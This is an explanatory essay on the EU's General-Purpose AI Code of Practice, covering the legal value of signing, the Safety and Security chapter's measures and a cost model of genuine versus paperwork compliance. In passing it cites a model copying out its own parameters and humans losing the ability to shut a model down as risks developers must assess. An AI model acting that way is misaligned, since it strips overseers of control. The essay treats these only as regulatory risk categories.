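# Do voluntary codes that offer legal certainty improve frontier AI safety practice?

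## What does a developer gain by signing the EU's AI safety code?

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) gives a developer an easier way to show that it obeys the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the EU. Developers that sign promise to document their models, respect copyright and, if their models are among the most capable, follow a list of safety and security measures.

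Governments offer companies this kind of trade in many fields, often because the law sets a broad duty and the companies know more than the regulator about how to carry it out. A code fills in the detail, and legal relief gives companies a reason to follow it. Supporters of such trades expect *substantive compliance*, in which a developer changes its tests, its safeguards and its decisions about whether to release a model. Sceptics expect *symbolic compliance*, in which the developer produces the required documents and procedures but otherwise carries on as before. The outcome depends largely on how much signing benefits the developer, because it has little reason to change an expensive release process for a benefit that non-signatories also get.

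### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can competently perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

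The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the wording in force since July 2026, lists four duties for developers of such models. They must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the regulator, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the Act's top class.

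That class is the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to it, and the Commission can add others by decision. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission interprets reportable incidents to include the theft of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model copying its own parameters out. The duties leave most practical questions open, such as how many tests are enough and how good security must be to count as adequate. A developer that guesses wrong risks a fine, and the Code is an attempt to answer such questions in advance.

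The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and seek fines. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. Christoph calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Signatories and non-signatories face the same limit on fines and the same duties. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those already in the Act.

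Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code between July 2024 and July 2025. They reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part, including developers. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code, while researchers and civil society groups may support the process. Developers therefore helped shape the terms on which the regulator now judges them. The drafters missed the article's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks, and developers received the finished text about three weeks before their duties began.

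The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with severe risks. Among other things, that chapter's signatories send the AI Office a *safety framework*, which describes how the developer assesses severe risks and responds when they rise, and a *model report* on each model's risks, tests and safeguards.

### How much can a safe harbour protect?

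A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from legal liability, or at least gives it milder treatment, if it acts in a specified way. Such rules vary considerably in strength. Suppose a developer's new model helps someone carry out a destructive cyberattack, and the regulator suspects that the developer tested too little before release.

If the developer's good conduct is only a *mitigating factor*, the regulator can still investigate, find a breach and impose a fine, and considers the conduct only when deciding how large the fine should be. An *affirmative defence* protects the developer more, because even if it did what the regulator alleges, it avoids liability if it can prove that it met the conditions of the defence. Under a *presumption of conformity*, the regulator must assume that a developer who followed a recognised standard obeyed the law, unless the regulator finds evidence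 to the contrary.

For a company that wants to plan ahead, a presumption is probably worth more than a defence, because it applies from the first day, before anyone has alleged anything, and gives the regulator a reason to hesitate before opening a case. One can still argue that a defence is stronger, since a proven defence ends the case, while a regulator with enough evidence can overturn a presumption.

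Some American states have offered the defence, but it has not always lasted. Colorado's AI Act included it until Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law drops the affirmative defence and instead gives companies 60 days to correct a violation, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

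Texas is now the better case. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, signed on 22 June 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The act forbids, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. A court cannot hold a developer liable, however, if the developer discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the developer substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework.

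These provisions, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls safe harbors, are narrower than that label suggests. On a plain reading, following the NIST framework protects a developer only if it also found the violation through its own review. Texas thus rewards companies for finding their own violations, which is closer to rewarding substantive compliance than rewarding them for having a policy would be. The same act also gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Companies get this presumption without doing anything, so it is hard to see what conduct it could encourage.

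### What the signature does in law

Under Article 53(4), a developer can show that it meets its duties in three ways. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request. It may follow a harmonised standard once there is one. If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55(2), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official text, has parallel wording for models with systemic risk.

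Only a harmonised standard, not the code, brings a presumption of conformity. The Commission draws this contrast in paragraph 100 of its guidelines, where it describes a code as a temporary tool until standards arrive. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in its policy database, wrongly states that compliance with the Code creates a presumption of conformity. A developer that relied on this would overestimate its protection. Lawmakers did little in 2026 to bring the stronger protection closer. The amending regulation of July 2026, reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, obliges the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, but not for general-purpose models.

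Signing narrows what a developer has to discuss with the regulator. In paragraph 94 of its guidelines, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A signatory and the AI Office can then argue about whether the company carried out a listed measure, which is much easier to prepare for than an argument about what "adequate" means in the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page also promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other developers. These benefits are real but not guaranteed, because the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means, and the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually. It could in theory find that a developer followed every measure in the Code and still broke the law. That would be an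 awkward case to bring, since the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

Signing may also reduce a developer's fines. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission *shall* take account of commitments *made* in a code when it sets a fine, while under paragraph 96 of the guidelines it *may* take account of commitments *implemented* in line with a code. If the promise alone counted, a box-ticking signatory would get the same reduction as a diligent one. The guidelines avoid this by tying the benefit to what the developer has carried out, but they rank below the Act. Neither text gives the size of the reduction, so a developer deciding whether to sign cannot know if it would save a tenth of a fine or half of it.

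By the scale above, the Code offers the weakest form of safe harbour, a mitigating factor, along with a promise about where the regulator will focus its scrutiny. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The guidelines also cover only the AI Act, so they don't protect a signatory that is sued for damages under liability law.

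Signing also adds little new liability. Article 101 lists the grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. Breaking a promise in the Code is not on the list. A signatory that falls short loses its easy way of showing compliance, and the AI Office may then ask whether it has also broken the Act.

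For its first two years, the Act let the Commission go further by approving a code through a formal implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The July 2026 amendment removed that power from Article 56, so paragraph 99 of the guidelines, which mentions it, is out of date. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, so the Code remains optional for developers.

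### What happens to a developer that declines

A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to convince the AI Office that it obeys the Act. Under paragraph 95 of the guidelines, it does this by reporting its measures to the Office and explaining how they satisfy the law, for instance through a *gap analysis* that compares its measures with those in the Code. The Office has set up a formal channel for these reports on its document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, on the ground that the Office understands less about what they are doing.

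This makes the arrangement a form of *comply or explain*, a type of regime best known from company law, in which a firm either follows a code's provisions or states why it does not. The EU's version for AI is stricter in one respect, because a developer that departs from the Code must show that it meets its binding legal duties another way, whereas a listed company that departs from a corporate governance code has usually broken no law. The audience also differs, because the gap analysis goes to the regulator in confidence, and investors, customers and rival developers may never learn how good it was.

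The Code also becomes a benchmark for companies that refused to sign it. The Commission suggests that non-signatories do a gap analysis, in which they compare their own practice with the Code's measures and explain each difference. This effect may be underrated, though the gap analysis is only an example and a developer could choose another method.

Signing saves a developer less trouble than the guidelines' contrast between signatories and other developers suggests. Signatories to the safety chapter must give the AI Office frameworks and model reports without being asked, but the Office expects proactive reporting from every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed. The extra burden on non-signatories is mainly follow-up questions, and the guidelines state only that they "may" face more of them. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School writing three months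 before the enforcement powers began, thought this difference would become a tangible incentive if the Office applied it visibly. Meta, then the most prominent developer outside the Code, would have to choose between joining and living with heavier scrutiny. If the Office instead questions everyone equally, or hardly anyone, a developer has little to lose by staying out.

The European Commission confirms in its answers on the signing process that signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time and decide again whether to sign when its text changes. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can therefore leave the Code and submit a gap analysis instead. Its duties under the Act would not change, but a sudden exit would surely attract the AI Office's attention, which is the main reason a reluctant signatory would stay.

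Apart from any help in proving compliance, signing gives a developer a place on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. There, the developer can argue for its own reading of a vague measure before an interpretation is settled. For a large company with a policy staff, this could well be worth more than the uncertain reduction in a fine.

### The good-faith year

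To encourage early signatures, the Commission added a promise for the first year. The AI Office would treat signatories that did not carry out all their commitments at once as acting in good faith and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The answers on the signing process are more guarded, stating that the Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments, for example because they might need time to put cybersecurity measures in place.

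The promise gave signatories no protection that other developers lacked. According to paragraph 115 of the guidelines, the Commission could not take any enforcement action in the year from 2 August 2025, because its powers began only on 2 August 2026. The duties already applied during that year, but the Commission could not fine any developer for neglecting them.

The promise may still have a little value. A developer that neglected a duty in, say, November 2025 was breaking the law at the time, which raises the question of whether the Commission might punish it later. The guidelines refer to fines for developers "not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026, which suggests that the Commission had no plans to pursue lapses already repaired by then, whether or not the developer had signed the Code. But the duration of an infringement affects the fine, so if a lapse continued past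 that date, only a signatory could cite the promise as a reason to disregard the early months. This advantage is small and applies only to a company that was still putting the Code into practice.

The AI Office made a more concrete offer of help. It undertook to work closely with developers in the first year, and with signatories in particular, so that new models could reach the European market without delay. This may have had some value to companies racing to release models. But signatories gained only a difference in degree, because the guidelines also invite any developer that foresees difficulties to contact the Office, and promise particular consideration to those bringing out their first model with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed.

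The Code's first year is a poor test of whether legal relief improves safety practice, because signatories and non-signatories were equally safe from fines. If signatories did better work in those twelve months, leniency is an unlikely reason. They may have been preparing for August 2026, protecting their reputations, or doing what they had already planned.

The AI Office's relationship with developers did not change abruptly when the year ended. The Office had spent the year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and developers discuss how the developers can better assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's page of answers about the date, the Office calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and writes that in one important way "nothing changes in August". It keeps its formal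 powers for cases that the dialogues do not settle.

The procedure for those cases gives signatories no special treatment where a developer would most want it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine. In an urgent case, where the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, even if the developer has signed the Code.

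## What does the Code ask for beyond existing practice?

Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* take on ten commitments, divided into 32 measures that range from testing during training to reporting accidents after release. Several leading developers had already published their own safety policies before the Code. For them, signing improves practice only where the chapter goes further than those policies or makes a company keep a promise it might otherwise have dropped.

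### One model's path through the chapter

Suppose a signatory is training a model that is turning out to be good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

The developer must first approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model is in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

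The framework centres on *risk tiers*, levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection. The developer must define them in measurable terms, and for each risk at least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a fill-in template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a tier for cyberattacks. It starts where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities, and monitor use for signs of crime. These figures and safeguards are illustrative, because the Code leaves both to the developer.

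The developer then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must examine four: that the model helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, that humans lose the ability to direct it or shut it down, and that someone uses it to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

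The developer must then run tests that draw out the model's full abilities, so the testers need to be at least as good as the criminals in the scenarios at getting hacking help out of the model. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer uses the results and the scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

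It then compares the model with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protection, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

The Code asks for safeguards on the model's behaviour and for security measures that protect its parameters from theft. The safeguards must be "appropriate" and hold up against people who try to break them. Examples range from filtering the training data to giving access only to vetted users. The security measures must at least withstand a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. They must also guard against insiders, including the model itself. An appendix lists specific protections, such as a register of every device that stores the parameters. The security rules work on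 a comply-or-explain basis, so a developer may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its model report.

The Code asks developers to send the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report contains a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

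After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. If attackers used it to seriously and irreversibly disrupt a power grid, the developer would have two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Code's requirements are lighter for some models. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different risk scenario, the developer can skip outside evaluation and the public summary of its report. Any model released before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A 2024 model that never went through the process can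 therefore be the basis for exempting a later model from part of it. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

### What developers had already promised

Companies began publishing safety policies of this kind in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed by December 2025. All twelve contain safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, eleven contain measures to protect parameters from theft, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine describe when the company would halt a release, and eight describe when it would halt development. A company that already kept such promises would find many of the steps described above familiar.

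These counts are the best available evidence of practice before the Code, but they probably overstate it. An element counted in a policy may be only a single vague sentence, and the counts don't measure whether the company acted on it. They also date from five months after the Code, so some of the promises may be a response to it. In July 2025 Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that no company framework comprehensively covered the four risks. By December, according to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

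Only DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed manipulation as a risk. Meta and the Emirati company G42 covered biological threats and cyberattacks, and Meta also covered chemical threats, but neither covered anything resembling loss of control. If every company on METR's list signed the Code, nearly all would have to begin assessing at least one new risk, and a few would have to begin assessing two.

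Some developers had no published policy. Twenty companies have pledged to publish one since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but METR found only twelve published policies. The French developer Mistral is not on METR's list, although it was among the first to sign the Code, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief for the European think tank interface. The chapter very likely required more new work from Mistral than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

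Soder and Prović think the chapter mirrors the policies of these larger developers but adds specifics, such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. They describe the Code as a whole as formalising norms that governments and companies had already largely agreed on. On this view, the main change is that companies now report to a regulator with legal powers. A company that once published a policy on its website, and could quietly ignore it, now sends the AI Office the full framework, followed by a report on each model.

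Papadatos sees more novelty in the analysis. Developers typically tested what a model could do and compared the result with a capability threshold. The chapter also requires *risk modelling*, which means tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is. Two models with the same score on a test of malware writing, for example, could pose quite different risks, depending on how many criminals would use each one, whether they have other tools that are just as good, and how quickly defenders would react.

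This would be a considerable advance if developers did it with numbers, but the chapter also allows a score of "moderate" as an estimate. A company can give that score after months of modelling or after a short meeting, although its justification in the model report should show the AI Office which it did.

The table sets the main measures beside METR's counts and sorts them roughly from the hardest to the easiest to satisfy with documents alone.

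| Measure | Companies with a similar element (of 12) | Could documents alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect parameters from theft (6.2) | 11 | No. An inspector can check for encryption and access controls. |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (9.3) | Not counted | Hardly. News of an incident can expose a missing report. |
| Make safeguards robust against attack (5.1) | 12, at varying strength | Partly. Anyone can try to break the safeguards of a released model. |
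| Test for the model's full abilities (3.2) | 7 | Partly. Weak tests are possible, but the AI Office can ask for more samples. |
| Withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable (4.2) | 9 | Partly. The rule is firm, but the developer decides when it applies. |
| Forecast when a model will pass the highest tier reached (1.1) | Not counted | Partly. Events can prove the forecast wrong. |
| Estimate probability and severity of harm (3.4) | Not counted | Largely. One word can be enough. |
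| Assign responsibility for risk (8.1) | 12, in some form | Largely. New job titles may change little. |
| Promote a healthy risk culture (8.3) | Not counted | Almost entirely. |

The measures that are hardest to fake mostly concern security and incidents. Nearly every company already had a policy on theft, so their security gains would come from better execution rather than new promises. The measures that add most to the published policies, such as estimates and forecasts, produce documents. The effect of these documents depends on what the developer does with them and how closely the AI Office reads them.

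The wording also sets a higher standard for measuring risk than for reducing it. Evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", and a developer can meet that standard with best practice, defined as whatever developers of such models accept as best. In a recital, signatories do recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art. Even so, if the whole industry settled for weak safeguards, a signatory could argue that weak safeguards were best practice, but it could not defend weak tests the same way.

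### A forecast and a culture

Under Measure 1.1, a developer must estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. Forecasts are not among the nine common elements that METR found in company policies, so this requirement was probably new to most signatories.

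For cyberattacks, METR's template has blanks for the probability of passing the tier within some number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the justification for them. To fill these in, the developer has to form a view about its own research, and anyone can later judge the forecast's accuracy by comparing it with the models the developer released.

A cautious developer could make its forecast nearly useless by giving a range of one to ten years, and the chapter attaches no consequence to being wrong. The forecast's practical value comes from comparing it with the safeguards that the developer says elsewhere in the framework it would need at each tier. If a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier in six months but would need a year to build those safeguards, the AI Office has a good reason to ask questions before the model exists. A developer that passes a tier long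 before its forecast would also find that awkward to explain.

Measure 8.3 is much more open-ended. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The chapter gives seven example indicators, including leaders who explain the framework to staff, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. A company can choose among these or find others.

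The culture section of METR's template has no blanks to fill in. Its nine statements, such as a promise to encourage unbiased assessments of risk, closely follow the chapter's indicators. A company could paste them into its framework as written without changing its practices, and readers could not tell from the framework whether anything had changed.

The Code's protection for whistleblowers is similarly loose. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts contained provisions on whistleblowers, while the final text refers to the existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. A promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks remains in Measure 8.3, but only as one of the example indicators. It would be more useful to US employees as a separate commitment.

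Open measures are useful, however, because rules that are too specific become obsolete, although Soder and Prović also note that rules that are too vague leave companies unsure what to do. If a detailed rule on culture required, say, a quarterly survey with a minimum score, companies would probably run the surveys and report high scores without necessarily improving their culture. The chapter also generally guards against literal-minded compliance, since signatories recognise that every measure must be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On that reading, pasted statements would not satisfy Measure 8.3. But to show this, the AI Office would have to ask for evidence from inside the company, such as the survey answers or what happened to staff who objected to a release.

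### Who is responsible for the risk?

Commitment 8 also contains a much more concrete measure. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities:

- *Oversight*, which means supervising how the company manages risk. The chapter suggests giving this to a board committee or an independent body.
- *Ownership*, which means managing the risks directly. This falls to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
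- *Support and monitoring*, which includes conducting risk assessments and falls to an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance*, which means telling the board or a similar body whether the arrangements are adequate. A head of internal audit might do this.

A signatory that adopts the suggested arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having fulfilled the measure. The chapter therefore offers a presumption of compliance for this one measure, although the Code as a whole carries no similar presumption in law.

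The most demanding condition is that the executive with the third responsibility, supporting and monitoring risk management, must not also be in charge of the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. For the hacking model, the person assessing the danger could not be the person who needs the model for a product. This would be a substantive change in a company where one executive had both jobs, because somebody with a different interest would take part in the release decision.

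Appointing a chief risk officer may also change nothing, because someone with two staff, no computing power for tests and no access to the training team could hold the title and have no influence. Measure 8.2 therefore requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate people, money, information and computing power to those responsible, but it doesn't specify amounts. Measure 8.1 is easier to check from an organisation chart, but Measure 8.2 probably matters more.

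The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, and notes how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for implementing each of the three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 alone, where it considers clarification most needed.

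A checklist makes the duty firmer for a developer that was doing little. Words such as "suitable" let it claim that almost any arrangement would do, and a published interpretation makes that claim harder to defend, even though the checklist is only a recommendation. The AI Office can also use the checklist to ask every company the same questions, which makes a missing board committee easier to notice.

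A developer that mainly wants to look compliant can use the same checklist to save work, creating the listed posts without considering which arrangement would suit its own risks. This danger is greater because the checklist covers the measure that was already the most concrete of the three, while the Code sets only priorities for resources and culture, which determine whether the posts have any influence. The checklist is probably still an improvement on balance, since a company that makes no executive responsible for risk is unlikely to have a powerful one managing it. It would be more useful if the AI Office also asked about budgets and overruled objections, rather than treating a completed checklist as sufficient.

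### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They were judging their own work, but they acknowledged its limits and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to hire many more technical staff. Outside assessments were nearly as favourable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopted it. Papadatos called the Code a massive step in the right direction. Both he and CSET overestimated the legal reward for signing, because they expected a presumption of conformity, but this doesn't affect their findings about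 the measures.

Both also saw the main weakness. The chapter requires a developer to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable, but lets the developer decide what is unacceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours and manufacturers cannot set their own limit. He accepts that regulators would struggle to set such limits for AI now, because the methods for measuring the risks are still young.

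CSET reported that assessments of leading companies had found acceptable levels of risk almost universally undefined. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, but these only identify when a model needs more protection, not how much risk may remain once that protection is in place. The chapter requires signatories to justify how their tiers and criteria keep risk acceptable, so it at least makes them write an argument that many had avoided.

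Defining tiers in advance does less than CSET expected to stop companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A developer may update its framework whenever it considers this appropriate, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company that wanted to release the hacking model could therefore raise its cyber tier, write a plausible explanation and go ahead. The regulator would see the change, which is some deterrent, but the public probably would not, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET thought this condition significantly reduced public scrutiny, while Papadatos praised public summaries as a requirement without mentioning it.

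Some frameworks contain *marginal-risk clauses*, under which a developer may consider pressing ahead with a more capable model because a rival has already released a potentially unsafe one. The argument is that if criminals can already get dangerous help elsewhere, a second source adds little harm. This may be true in a particular case, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). Under the chapter, the developer that wants to release the model still makes the first judgement on whether circumstances are exceptional.

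## When does legal certainty change conduct?

The Code leaves so many judgements to developers that a signature alone is weak evidence of how a company will behave. A developer decides once whether to sign, then decides for each measure whether to do the work or only write documents describing it. The AI Office also treated signing and implementing as separate steps in its good-faith promise for the first year, set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

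*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) sorts the companies in an industry by these two decisions. Leaders join a voluntary programme and do the work, while laggards join without doing it. Loners do the work without joining, and free riders do neither. Lenox was writing about programmes that go beyond the law, so his free riders broke no rules. But a developer that neither follows the Code nor takes equivalent measures breaks the AI Act. Otherwise his categories fit the Code well. The number of signatories is a poor measure of success because it includes both leaders and laggards.

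### What a cost-minded developer would do

Suppose that a signatory cares only about money. Call S the cost of really carrying out the Code's safety measures, and P the cost of producing the paperwork alone. Let q be the chance that the AI Office finds the shortfall and the developer has to pay a fine, and F the size of that fine. Implementing the Code costs S. Box-ticking costs P plus an expected fine of q × F. The developer therefore implements when

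S − P < q × F.

The costs and probabilities in this example and its variations are invented. Suppose real implementation costs €60 million (S), paperwork costs €5 million (P) and the fine is €150 million (F). Real implementation then costs €55 million more than paperwork, so the developer does the work only if it thinks the probability of a fine (q) is above about 0.37 (55 ÷ 150). If that probability is one in four, paperwork would cost €42.5 million on average, including fines, and the developer would choose it over real implementation.

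Now suppose the Commission cuts the possible fine to €100 million for every signatory. The developer then implements the Code only if q exceeds 55 ÷ 100, or 0.55. The reduction may attract signatures, but it also lowers the expected fine for box-ticking, so the AI Office would have to catch shortfalls much more often to get the developer to do the same work. If only developers that implement the Code get the reduction, a box-ticker still risks €150 million and the threshold stays at 0.37.

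A lower fine for implementers has no effect here, because the model assumes that they never pay one. In practice the Commission might fine a diligent developer too, since the Act's duties are vague and the two could disagree about what counts as adequate testing. Call the chance of this r. Implementing then costs S plus r times whatever fine an implementer would face, and the thresholds change:

| Who gets the lower fine | Lowest q at which implementing is cheaper, if r = 0 | The same, if r = 0.1 |
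|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Every signatory | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Only implementers | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Legal certainty, strictly speaking, is a fall in r. If a clear code reduces r from 0.1 to zero, the threshold with no fine reduction falls from 0.47 to 0.37, even though the AI Office is no better at catching anyone. The threshold falls because the developer can be more confident that money spent on safety will protect it. Giving certainty to box-tickers has the opposite effect, because it lowers q, and a low q lets them save the €55 million.

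The EU's rule on fines could fit either of the table's last two rows, because the guidelines reward commitments that a developer has carried out, while the Act, read literally, rewards the promise alone. Developers get other benefits just by signing. For example, the European Commission expects signatories to enjoy "increased trust", and they get their seat on the taskforce however well they carry out the measures.

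Benefits of this kind can persuade a company to sign, but they affect its later conduct only if it can lose them, because otherwise leaders and laggards both keep them. Suppose the Commission's trust is worth €30 million to a developer, and the AI Office would withdraw that trust if it found a shortfall. A box-ticker then risks losing €180 million instead of €150 million, and the threshold falls to 0.31.

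### When the costs and fines are different

The result depends heavily on F, the size of the fine. Under the Act, a developer with a turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million for a breach. If real implementation costs €55 million more than paperwork, it would not be worthwhile for that developer even if a fine were certain. Alphabet's maximum exceeds €9 billion, so a chance of about 0.6% would be enough if the Commission imposed the full amount, which it probably wouldn't for a first lapse. According to the European Commission's text of Article 101, fines must be proportionate and reflect the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

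A smaller developer would probably spend less than €60 million on implementation, although some costs, such as hiring specialists to test for dangerous capabilities, hardly depend on turnover. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, and a company that earns most of its money in Europe might fear that much more than a €15 million fine. F should therefore include the sales lost if a model is withdrawn.

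S includes more than salaries and computing power. If thorough testing delays a release by a month, and the developer expects to lose €200 million of business to a rival in that time, S rises to €260 million. Even the certainty of a €150 million fine would then not justify the work. The Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market could matter most in this case, because a developer that only ticks boxes would also have to worry about delay. The developer's gains from safety work, such as fewer embarrassing incidents and more trust from business customers, should also be subtracted from S. A developer for which those gains exceed the costs needs no legal incentive.

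A real company can also implement some measures properly and others superficially. Keeping an accurate register of every device that stores a model's parameters might cost €1 million more than faking one, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon. Thorough testing might cost €20 million more than superficial testing, and few outsiders could tell the difference. If the company expects a 50% chance of a €10 million fine for a false register and a 10% chance of a €100 million fine for weak tests, it minimizes its expected costs by keeping an accurate register and skimping on the tests. A cost-minded signatory would be diligent where inspection is easy, even if the measures that are hard to inspect matter more for safety.

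### How signing affects the chance of a fine

Before the AI Office's powers began in August 2026, q was effectively zero for everyone. It remains close to zero for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, because the Act gives their developers until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

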